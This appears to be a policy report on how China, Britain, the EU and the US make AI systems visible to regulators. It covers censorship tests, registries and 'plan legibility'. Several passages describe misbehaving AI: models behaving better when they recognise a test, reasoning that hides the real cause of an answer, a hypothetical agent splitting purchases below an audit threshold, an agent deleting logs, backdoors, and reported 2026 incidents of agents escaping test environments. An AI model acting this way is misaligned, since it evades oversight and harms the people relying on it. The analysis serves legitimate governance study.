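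Even a perfect score leaves a model's true failure rate uncertain. A model with a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 still has about a 5% chance of answering 1,000 questions without a mistake, so a perfect score on that many questions shows only that the true rate is probably below 3 in 1,000.

These figures overstate how well the test detects the behaviour, because they assume that the behaviour is as likely in the test as in ordinary use. Some behaviour appears only after a long conversation, or when the model has access to a tool such as a web browser, and no number of single questions will reveal it. A model that can recognise a test may also behave better during it.

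The company also has a good deal of influence over its own score. It writes the questions, runs the test and marks the answers, unless it hires an outside firm. Under TC260-003, at least three people in positions of responsibility, including the company's legal representative, sign an in-house assessment and so are answerable for it. But the 2025 standard suggests that companies use a bank of risk questions to improve the model and then test it again, and it doesn't bar those questions from the final test. A model could therefore score well because it was improved using the same questions. The rounds of testing by officials are a useful check on this, provided the officials write their own questions.

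None of the clauses requires the company to explain how its model reaches an answer. The standard does require the company to give users a summary of the models and algorithms, but this summary might include only the name of the model the tutor runs on. The tests give the state evidence of compliance with its content rules.

### Why counting refusals understates censorship

Chinese chatbots are known abroad for refusing to discuss the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square. Outsiders can easily count refusals, but the standard suggests that they are only part of the censorship. A model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions in the second refusal bank, which includes Chinese history and politics, so its developer has to teach it to answer many sensitive questions in an acceptable way. If a pupil asks the tutor about the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward and gets a long answer that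 leaves out how many people died, a count of refusals will miss the omission.

To catch such omissions, a researcher would have to compare the model's answers with the historical record. She could also ask the same questions in Chinese and in English, or ask a model from another country, and see which facts are missing.

She would probably find some of the censorship even in a copy of the model she downloaded and ran herself. The 2025 standard applies the 90% pass mark to the model's direct output, before any further processing, so a company cannot meet it just by placing a keyword filter between the model and the user. It has to train the model itself to avoid the 31 risks. Foreigners who download the weights get a model with that training but without the website's filters.

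### Updates, internal use and research

All of this evidence concerns the model the company tested, which may not be the one pupils use a year later. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 filings up to November 2025, found that the registry tracks families of models and rarely shows individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and its later reasoning model R1 share a single entry under the company's name, and the many versions of Alibaba's Qwen also share one. A few developers filed again after updates in 2022 and 2023, but the published data generally don't show updates.

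The 2025 standard requires companies to have a procedure for repeating their in-house assessment after "important" updates, and an assessor should check that records of it exist. But the company decides which updates are important. If it retrained the tutor to be more encouraging, it might regard this as only a change of tone, even though the tutor could also become more willing to agree with a pupil's mistakes.

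Other systems never enter the register. Qian lists internal corporate use, research (including military research) that does not lead to a public service, and services that Chinese companies operate overseas. A laboratory's most capable model is often unreleased, and the laboratory's own engineers may use it for months to write code or run experiments. A register of public services will usually record such a model late, if ever.

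This gap also matters outside China. In 2026 American laboratories disclosed incidents in which their AI agents reached outside computer systems during training or evaluation. Officials would probably have learned very little about these events in advance from a register like China's. A model in training is not yet a public service, so it would not need a filing. If the same model was already on sale, its filing would describe the product that customers use, not an experiment in which the model had different tools and fewer restrictions.

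The tests attached to the filing would not have helped much either, because they cover answers to questions, while an agent can do harm through a series of actions. The 2025 standard requires companies to monitor what users type for malicious attacks and to separate the computers that train a model from those that serve the public. These are sensible precautions against hackers and data leaks, but they do not require anyone to monitor what the model itself does on a network.

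Chinese standard-setters have considered more autonomous systems. TC260-003 told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons. It attached no test to this advice, and the 2025 standard omits the passage.

After such an incident, officials could at least use a register to find out whom to call. To learn of the incident at all, they would need mandatory accident reporting or some form of access to laboratories before release. Pi and colleagues mention proposals to link registers to incident reports so that officials could trace a harm to a particular system.

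### Can officials judge what they receive?

The best-known evidence of what filings tell the regulator is a meeting at which ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors to explain their algorithms to CAC officials, but this is one report from the registry's early days. Sheehan and Du drew a fairly optimistic lesson from the period. In their view, officials did not know what information they lacked before the registry existed, and even a rough outline of each algorithm let them see where to demand more. They compare this with China's early attempts to control the internet, which looked clumsy and which many people called futile, until the government learned enough about the industry to make them work.

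Pi and colleagues are more cautious. They could not observe how officials verify technical submissions or whether officials have the capacity to do so, and they are unsure whether anyone can fully check files this detailed.

Reading a chatbot's answers takes time but little technical knowledge. If officials repeated the 1,000-question test for all 133 services that completed a filing in September and October 2026, and spent a minute on each answer, they would need about 2,200 hours, or roughly seven people working full time for the two months. Several rounds of testing would multiply that, but a national regulator could surely find the staff. It would have much more trouble finding people who can tell whether a description of a model's architecture is accurate, or whether it has any bearing on the model's behaviour.

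The CAC can borrow some of that expertise. The organisations that drafted the 2025 standard include the national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the police ministry and several leading universities. They also include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, all of which develop AI models. This gives officials access to people who understand the technology, but it also gives the companies a say in what the tests measure and how strict they are.

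The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology write in their introduction that it is unclear how enforceable its stricter measures are, given the fierce competition in the industry and how quickly companies replace their models.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability could in principle give a regulator information that the tests leave out. Suppose officials worry that the tutor recognises their test accounts and behaves better with them. Asking more questions from the same accounts will not show whether it does. A researcher with the right tools could look for an internal pattern that becomes active when the model treats a conversation as a test, suppress it, and see whether the answers get worse.

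She would need the model's weights to do this, but the test accounts in the large-model filing give her only its answers. Unless the developer publishes the weights, the state would have to demand a kind of access that Sheehan and Du found no evidence of in the registry.

The methods themselves are the bigger obstacle. An was hopeful about them in 2023, arguing that rapid progress in explainable AI had supplied a technical basis for opening the black box. An distinguishes models that people can understand directly from models that need an explanation after the fact. A short list of scoring rules is the first kind, and an official could work through it by hand. Large language models are the second kind, and the explanations can be incomplete. A method that finds a pattern for "this is a test" in a model may miss a second pattern with the same function. Officials therefore cannot safely conclude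 that a pattern is absent because the method did not find it.

Reading the model's written reasoning would take much less effort. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an official could read them without special tools. An agent's steps may include a plan, so reading them is the closest a regulator can easily come to plan legibility today.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that the correct answer is C. If the model then switches from B to C and justifies C without mentioning the note, its written reasoning has omitted the real cause. Models have done this in experiments, so an innocent-looking explanation is weak evidence that a model is harmless. An incriminating explanation is more informative. If an agent writes that it will delete the logs to hide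 a mistake, a supervisor has good reason to stop it, even though other agents may delete logs without writing down such a plan.

China's content rules could make a model's displayed reasoning less reliable as evidence. The 2025 standard defines model-generated content as whatever the model outputs directly, which on a plain reading includes any reasoning it displays. A company whose model reasons openly about a forbidden subject before giving an approved answer therefore has a motive to train the reasoning as well. The model may learn to stop considering the subject or only to stop writing about it, and officials reading the output would have trouble telling which. The same training could also teach a model to keep other things out of its written plans.

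A regulator that wanted a model's reasoning to be honest would do better to exempt that reasoning from the content test and let companies hide it from the public, while inspectors kept access to the original. This would make the system more legible to the state but less so to its users. The CAC would also have to tolerate text in the reasoning that it would never allow in an answer, which may be difficult for an agency mainly concerned with content.

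The 2025 standard requires companies to check their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular word or image. This is currently the closest Chinese practice comes to an internal examination of a model. An assessor checks that the company has a technical method and records of using it, but the standard does not specify which method, or how many backdoors it should be able to find. Officials could make the requirement considerably stricter with existing techniques, by hiding a backdoor in a test model, giving the model to the company, and seeing whether its method finds the backdoor.

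## Why governments want to see into AI systems

Chinese officials read a chatbot's answers closely but ask for very little information about how it produces them. This is partly because the rules began with a dispute over who decides what Chinese people read. Other purposes, such as protecting couriers, came later. Officials can pursue most of the rules' purposes without understanding how a model works.

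### Control over what people read

In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao, his news app and by then the most popular in China, did not need an editor-in-chief. An algorithm matched stories to each reader's interests, and Zhang did not think the company should instil values in anyone. On 23 December the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, argued in an editorial that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms.

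In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) argues that the rules on recommendation algorithms grew out of a dispute over the news app Toutiao. Since 1949 the Chinese Communist Party had largely controlled which news was prominent. Private media and websites made this harder, but officials could still find the person who had decided to feature a story. Toutiao used an algorithm to make that decision and gave each reader a different selection, so officials no longer had one front page to check.

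The authorities responded by putting pressure on ByteDance. In September 2017 the website of the *People's Daily* attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. That December the CAC's Beijing office summoned Toutiao's managers, and two days later the app replaced its feed of social news with one named after a slogan of President Xi Jinping's. ByteDance then tried to be more open, holding an event in January 2018 on making algorithms transparent, at which a senior engineer explained how Toutiao worked. In April the CAC had app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently banned a joke-sharing app also owned by ByteDance. Zhang apologised in public and promised to bring the algorithms into line with national values.

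Explaining its algorithm seems to have gained ByteDance very little. Officials complained about vulgar content and dubious medical advertisements, among other things, but not about being unable to understand the algorithm. They wanted it to recommend different things, and someone to be held responsible if it did not.

The filing trigger reflects the same priority, since it depends on a service's influence over the public rather than the damage it could do. The requirement that generative AI uphold "core socialist values" and American rules on political bias in AI both concern a model's output, so this interest is not limited to one-party states. For all these purposes, a government needs to test how a system behaves, know who is responsible for it and have the power to demand changes.

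### Accountability for harm

The first known Chinese proposal for an algorithm registry came after a student died in 2016 following a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on Baidu's search engine. Liu Deliang, a legal scholar, argued that without a registry neither regulators nor the public could tell whether Baidu had tampered with its search results for money.

Four years later, public anger led China to add protections for workers to the rules. China had about six million food couriers in 2020, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98% of the market. Their algorithms set couriers' routes, deadlines and pay. That September the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation, based partly on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists, which described couriers running red lights and dying in traffic to meet the deadlines. Ele.me responded by letting customers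 choose to wait five minutes longer, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible time. Many commentators thought these changes passed the problem on to customers.

In July 2021 seven government agencies told delivery platforms to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of the strictest one. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms then required platforms to protect couriers' pay and rest. Advisers who worked on those rules told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the reaction to it were the reason for this requirement. He thinks the CAC is unusually sensitive to public anger because it monitors and censors online discussion. If he is right, accountability and political control are hard to separate, since a harm that angers many people online will get the CAC's attention sooner than one nobody discusses.

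The evidence an inspector needs depends on the harm. The same rules forbid unreasonable price discrimination based on a user's characteristics. An inspector could look for this by checking the price of the same hotel room at the same moment from two accounts, one with a history of expensive bookings and one without. She would have to repeat the comparison many times to rule out random promotions, but she would not need the code. For an addictive feed, she would want to know what the company trained it to maximise, because a feed that maximises viewing time will probably keep people up late even if every video in it is harmless.

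Even an accurate description of a recommendation algorithm would leave out some harmful decisions, because staff make them outside the algorithm. An employee of another news app told Sheehan that whenever its monthly users began to fall, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds, and the numbers recovered.

The CAC's campaign on platform algorithms, which began in November 2024, is the best evidence that regulators still care about such harms. It also shows that they prefer to get platforms to make changes and public commitments, which are easy to count. The number of couriers injured would be a better measure of success, but reducing accidents takes much longer than publishing a commitment.

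Meituan claims in its public filing that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest, but even that may be too short if the algorithm learned from couriers who ran red lights. An engineering manager at one delivery platform told Sheehan in 2022 that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. Sheehan did not try to measure whether couriers benefited, but anecdotal evidence suggested that their work was still gruelling and precarious.

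Citizens can make some use of the system themselves by switching off recommendations, asking for an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects them, and complaining loudly enough for regulators to notice. Organising is much riskier. Police often detained the leaders of couriers' strikes in the years before the rules came out, while officials were preparing to address some of the same grievances.

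The registry also gives citizens little help with complaints against the state. One expert whom the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use, such as a model for assessing teachers. China's registry has a similar public entry for each algorithm but covers the private sector. A courier can look up Meituan's dispatch algorithm but not the software that the police use to watch strike leaders. Sheehan concludes that the regulations give Chinese citizens meaningful protection from companies but not the same protection from the party-state.

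### Managing an industry

The Chinese government also wants AI companies to grow. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), it aims to make AI a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. It supports companies with investment funds, state-backed laboratories and subsidised computing power.

This gives companies a chance to influence the rules. By 2020 officials were preparing to regulate "deepfakes", realistic fake images and recordings made with AI. Tencent, which owns games, streaming services and a film studio, had plenty of legitimate uses for the technology. In a report, its research institute called the word unscientific and proposed the milder "deep synthesis", a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media. The CAC adopted the term in 2022, along with a broad definition similar to Tencent's. The regulation covered AI-generated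 text as well as fake videos, so Tencent may have helped make the rules broader than officials had originally planned.

Local governments have their own reasons to count algorithms. Shenzhen pays up to one million yuan per registered algorithm, so its officials need to know that each algorithm exists and that its owner qualifies for the subsidy. They would need more information to spend the money well, but a long list of registered algorithms already helps a city that wants to show its AI industry is growing.

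On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Chinese law firm, the proposal would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

A company would need a licence to export a model's core technology, such as its weights or source code, if the model took at least 10^26 calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters (another name for weights), or ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk (2026) reported that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold by 20 October, while four had passed the size threshold. The ranking test is much vaguer, because the draft names no ranking body and a place in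 the top ten on one narrow measure might be enough.

The draft would not restrict most ordinary use abroad. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a foreign customer could still send questions to a restricted model in China and receive answers, but a company that installed the model on infrastructure abroad would be exporting the technology. AI technologies already in the public domain, for example through open-source release, would be exempt.

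The bans and licences were only proposed, but a temporary registration requirement took effect the same day. It applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or passes into foreign control. It also covers exports already under way. The exporter reports the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026).

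The trigger for foreign control would cover cases like Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese authorities later had the deal reversed. ChinaTalk found no interim registration like this one in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and believes the government is gathering data before it decides what to license. The commerce ministry gave reporters much the same reason, saying it wanted to learn about demand for exports, manage them better and prevent risks.

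The proposal does not appear to have been finalized. Consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Global Times, still described the controls as proposed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) did the same when it was posted on 3 December, though its text seems to date from the consultation period. On 20 November, Akin considered the scope of the registration unsettled.

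For this purpose, the state needs to know who holds a technology and where it is going. A few figures on the size and performance of AI models help officials decide which transfers matter. Officials could do all this without knowing how any of the models reason.

### The fear of losing control of AI

Chinese officials use "controllable" in two senses that are easy to confuse. RAND reports that in April 2025 Xi called for an "autonomously controllable" AI ecosystem. He meant that China should be able to build its own hardware and software, so that a foreign government could not cut off the supply. The other sense is that an AI system follows its operator's instructions, which a model might not do even if it ran entirely on Chinese chips.

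When the commerce ministry explained the export proposal, its spokesperson said the government wanted to prevent abuse and ensure that AI always remained under human control. The ministry's main example was AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection. It worried about attacks on infrastructure, defence and government systems, and about non-state groups obtaining the technology. The spokesperson also warned of AI getting out of control, but most of the explanation concerned people who would use AI to do harm.

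An export ban can keep a dangerous program from leaving China, but it does not require a Chinese laboratory to show that it can stop its agents. China's binding rules on this are still limited. The May 2026 opinions on agents are a policy document, and the 2025 standard for generative AI dropped an earlier warning about systems that might deceive people or copy themselves.

There are signs that more regulation could follow. In 2019 the CAC had a state-backed industry alliance set up a committee to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and within four years binding rules covered both. In September 2023 the alliance founded another committee, with the same director, on AI safety and security. Sheehan regards such committees as a useful preview of Chinese regulation. But the newer committee had existed for three years by the time of the export proposal, so binding rules on its subject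 have not come as quickly.

### Does control require understanding?

People can sometimes control a system without understanding it. A train passenger who knows nothing about engines can still use the emergency brake in a fire, because she can see the flames, the brake works whenever she pulls it, and stopping a burning train is usually safer than letting it keep moving.

An AI agent can deprive its supervisor of the first of these advantages. Suppose an agent buys supplies for a city's hospitals and has learned that orders large enough to trigger an audit arrive late. Over six weeks, it splits one large purchase into forty small ones, each just below the audit threshold. An official must approve every order, so the agent is under human control throughout. She has no reason to refuse any of them because no single order looks wrong, though she would stop the plan on the first day if she could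 read it.

Instead of reading the agent's plan, the city could cap what the agent may spend with each supplier in a month, and the cap would hold whatever the agent intended. Such limits often take less work than understanding the agent, and they may be more reliable because no one can yet explain a model well. However, whoever sets them has to anticipate the harm, and tight limits also prevent the agent from doing useful things. A government that wants to give an agent more freedom therefore needs to know more about what the agent is planning.

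So control does not always require understanding, and where it does, understanding the plan may be enough.

### Why a ruler might prefer obedience

A ruler might reply that he has never understood his governors or generals either, so he judges them by results and dismisses those who disappoint him. AI is in some ways easier to manage, because officials can put a thousand questions to a model in an afternoon and have it retrained if they dislike the answers. The party took roughly this approach with Toutiao and got what it wanted.

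An official may even benefit if other people cannot understand an AI system. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of how AI supports authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, argues that AI extends the reach of these practices, lowers their cost and obscures who is accountable. If a program puts a journalist on a list of people barred from travel, the police can blame the program, its developer can blame the data, and the minister can say he knew nothing about it.

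Censorship also works better when people do not notice it. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes three methods, which the political scientist Margaret Roberts calls fear (threatening people), friction (making information tiresome to find) and flooding (burying it under other material). Obvious threats can backfire by drawing attention to the subject. Ranking a post low in a feed carries less of this risk, but only while users cannot tell why they never saw the post.

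These are good reasons to keep information from the public, but not from the ruler, who could receive a full explanation of the feed and publish none of it. Deniability does give officials a reason to avoid plan legibility, because a minister who has read an agent's plan, or could have read it, cannot plausibly claim afterwards that its actions surprised him. This applies to elected officials too, since they must answer to voters and courts.

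### What an obedient system may fail to tell its ruler

The best argument on the other side is that autocrats are already short of honest information, partly because censorship removes complaints the government would have wanted to hear. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* suggests that China manages this trade-off between censorship and information by leaving the internet open enough for the central government to monitor, while preventing people from using it to liberate themselves.

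*Spirals of Delusion*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), mainly argues that AI can undermine autocratic regimes by reinforcing their ideologies and fantasies at the expense of a better understanding of the world (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*).

Suppose the police in one town question anyone who complains online about dirty water, and people there stop complaining. A model trained on complaints from across the province will then rate the town's water as fine. The province spends its repair money elsewhere, and the next year's data contain even fewer complaints from the town. All of this can happen without the officials or the model disobeying anyone. The people who know about the water have learned to keep quiet, whereas in a democracy a local newspaper or an opposition candidate might eventually bring it up.

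A larger model or more data of the same kind would not solve this, because the complaints would still be missing. Interpretability would not solve it either, since a researcher who could follow every step of the model's reasoning would find a sensible inference from misleading data. The governor would learn more by sending someone to test the water. This argument therefore gives rulers more reason to want reliable data and independent checks on results than to want an explanation of the model.

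A developer that trains a model to give approved answers may also teach it to tell officials what they want to hear. If the model's private reasoning pointed to a failed harvest but its report to the ministry predicted a good one, an official who could read both would know to investigate. The ministry could also reduce this risk by using a model without that training, since the tests for public services do not apply to systems that an organisation uses only internally.

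It is less clear that rulers will act on any of this. *Spirals of Delusion* makes an argument about how regimes are likely to behave, and it does not measure how much AI has misled any particular leader. If its argument is right, the leaders with the worst information will often be the last to notice. Autocrats may therefore not try to understand their AI systems better even when they need to, because a leader who believes his system works has no reason to.

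### Which motives create demand for plan legibility

A government's strongest reason to want AI agents' plans to be readable is the fear of losing control, because an agent may do serious damage before its actions look suspicious. Demand for readable plans will probably grow as governments give agents longer tasks and broader permissions.

Censors have had less reason to look inside AI systems, since they can usually wait for the text and delete it. That could change with agents that can book coaches, order banners and send several thousand people individual invitations to the same square. Each message could be harmless on its own, and the coaches would have left before the censors recognised a protest. Chinese law already treats the capacity to mobilise people as a reason for oversight, so the agency that mainly polices text could also become interested in agents' plans.

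Holding a company accountable for an AI system takes records of what the system did more than plans written in advance. When a courier dies trying to meet a delivery app's deadline, her family and the inspector want to know why the app set it, and an explanation would still be useful to them a week later. A plan would help only if the company had kept it and the software had followed it.

Industrial policy creates almost no demand for AI agents to have legible plans. The draft export controls classify agents by measures such as the depth of the tasks they can carry out, their accuracy and their success rate. Agents that score high on these measures can pursue long plans with little help, and they are the agents whose plans a supervisor would most want to read. The exporter must report what the agent can do and who will receive it, but not whether anyone can tell what it plans to do next.

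## How Britain, the European Union and the United States make AI visible to the state

China's register covers companies' software but not the state's own. In Britain, a government department that puts a chatbot on its website must publish a record of how it works, while a company can launch one without registering it anywhere.

### Britain's register of its own algorithms

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that British public bodies use to describe their algorithms. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives as examples a model that scores people to help decide whether they qualify for benefits and a chatbot on a council's website. The government requires central government departments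 and some of the bodies attached to them to complete a record for each such tool, and encourages the rest of the public sector to do so.

The standard was voluntary when the government introduced it in 2021, and few organisations took part. Pi and colleagues found fewer than ten registered tools in 2022 and roughly 80 by 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the total at 125 by April 2026. Most of this growth came after the standard became compulsory, which Pi and colleagues date to February 2024 and the OECD article to 2025. Both dates are defensible, because the government announced the requirement in February 2024 but did not publish the details until that December, in its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024).

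Each record has a short summary and a longer section on the tool's purpose, operation and effects. Anyone can read both, search the records by organisation, function or region, and sign up for alerts. This makes the tools far more legible to the public than the algorithms in the CAC's Word documents. A senior official in each organisation is responsible for the accuracy of its records, but nobody outside the organisation checks whether they are true. A department also faces no formal penalty for using a tool without a record.

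Hampshire and Thames Valley Police developed software to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse, and published a record of it in 2022, before deploying it. The record describes the data behind the tool and lists 46 risk factors, which is much more than a Chinese public filing contains. In it, the police also promised an impact assessment before the tool went into use. By 2025 they had neither published the assessment nor updated the record. Pi and colleagues learned from another source that the project was on hold, so the police may have kept their promise. But a victim of abuse could not tell from the record whether officers were using the tool to assess her risk.

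In 2022, a House of Lords committee recommended regular reviews of entries, along with some form of penalty for missing or incomplete ones. According to *Working in the open*, by the Government Digital Service, which runs the standard, the service analysed the published records in March 2026 to see how well they increased public understanding and trust. This analysis was not an audit of the tools themselves.

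The British government learns about private companies' most advanced models mainly through its AI Security Institute, which tests some of them before release. The institute relies on developers' agreement, because no British law requires them to hand over a model. Britain also has a compulsory register, but it does not involve testing.

### What Pi, Li and Singh concluded from the comparison

Pi and colleagues chose Britain and China because both countries make registration compulsory but have very different political systems. They read the official rules, guidance and templates, and compared the two registers' aims, legal basis, coverage, information requirements, and arrangements for publication and updates. They also analysed the public entries to see who had registered what.

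They concluded that a register can do three things besides inform the public. It can give an overview of an industry or a public sector, even when the individual entries are poor. It can support oversight if registration is compulsory, someone verifies the entries and non-compliance has consequences. And it can give a government a base for further rules, as in 2025, when China added requirements for labelling AI-generated content to its existing procedures. The British standard has changed much less since its pilot.

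The evidence is strongest for the first function, because the researchers produced such an overview themselves from public files. The second is harder to establish, because their sources describe how the registers are supposed to work. The researchers acknowledge that they could not observe daily practice, that two countries do not represent every kind of register, and that they did not try to measure effectiveness.

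The third function helps a regulator keep up with a new technology. But it also lets an agency extend its control a little at a time, by adding a question to a form, with less public debate than a new system would attract.

### What the EU can demand from large platforms

Weibo's public filing included a formula but did not explain how the company calculates its "interaction rate coefficient". A European official could use the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, to ask a large platform for this kind of detail.

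The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, regulators can require them to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms. Approved researchers can also request internal data to study risks such as harm to children's mental health. In January 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, used its powers to request internal documents about the social network X's recommendation system, and technical access to examine how posts spread.

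Each of these platforms must also pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year, and must publish the auditor's report. An auditor who depends on a platform for fees has some reason to be lenient, but the audit is still more independent than a platform's assessment of itself. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data.

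The Commission has also applied the DSA to generative AI. It opened an investigation into X in January 2026 after sexually explicit manipulated images made with X's Grok tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### The EU's register of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has a register closer to China's, but the criteria for registration differ. Chinese services must file if they could influence the public, while the European database covers systems that could harm people in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit, education and policing. Suppliers register these systems, as do public authorities that use them. Most of the database is public, but entries on policing and migration go into a restricted section. Suppliers usually assess for themselves whether their systems meet the law's requirements.

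These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, from 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension.

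The Commission had also tried to drop the registration duty for companies that decide their system is not high-risk even though it works in one of the sensitive areas. A company might argue, for example, that its recruitment software only sorts applications into folders. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that legislators kept the duty and only reduced the information required. Without registration, officials would not know that a company had made such a decision and so could not check it.

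### Documents and questions for AI developers

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Since August 2025, developers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for large-scale risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

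Developers keep most of the documentation until someone asks for it, whereas Chinese companies submit their files at the outset. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules by requesting documents, evaluating models itself, ordering corrections and imposing fines. The Act also allows it to ask for source code, a power that Sheehan and Du found no sign of in China's registry manual.

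The European Commission sent its first requests later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In the first, the Commission asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models already on the market. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which adds that the Commission did not name them and that a request does not imply a breach. A Chinese developer that sells in Europe may therefore have to answer to both Chinese and EU authorities.

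Lawyers describe the requests differently. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". His firm represents AI providers, so he may well be right about the date. The title probably makes little practical difference, because the Act allows fines for model developers that ignore a request or give misleading answers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the major companies all replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

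On 6 November the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her saying that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If she is right, a reporting duty alone could not have solved the problem, because a company can report only what it has noticed.

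According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This question comes close to plan legibility, because it concerns whether a developer can still follow what its model is doing. So far the Commission has only asked for information and has not required developers to keep their models' reasoning readable.

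It is also unclear how far the AI Act applies to these incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised doubts about whether it covers models that escape from testing, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about its reach. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The exemption would be harder to invoke for a developer retesting a model already on sale, but for an unreleased model it could leave much the same gap as China's register of public services.

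The incidents have increased pressure for outside checks. In an open letter summarised in Uuk's newsletter, civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify such claims, such as how much computing power a company has used.

### The United States: government as customer

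The United States has no general federal law that requires companies to register AI models or submit them for testing. A 2020 presidential order did require federal agencies to publish yearly inventories of their own AI uses. The 2024 inventories listed more than 1,700 uses, excluding those of the armed forces and intelligence agencies. In 2025, guidance from the White House budget office added minimum requirements for "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about benefits. An agency must test such a system before using it and assess its effects. If the system does not meet the requirements, the agency must stop using it unless its own chief AI officer grants a waiver. The American inventories therefore lead to more substantial requirements than the British records do, though officials still mostly check their own agencies' compliance.

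The government has more influence over private models as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that tells agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Procurement guidance issued in December requires sellers to supply documentation about their models and give users a way to report biased answers. Sellers can show compliance by providing such things as the model's standing instructions and test results, and the order advises agencies to avoid demanding the weights where practicable. A seller that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model.

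Like China's content standard, the order concerns a model's political output. But a Chinese company that fails the test cannot offer its chatbot to the public, while an American company that fails loses only its federal customers. A developer may still prefer to train one model for all its customers, in which case the government's preferences as a buyer could affect the answers ordinary users receive.

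### State laws and the White House accord

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at developers of the most advanced models. California's has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks, as well as a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

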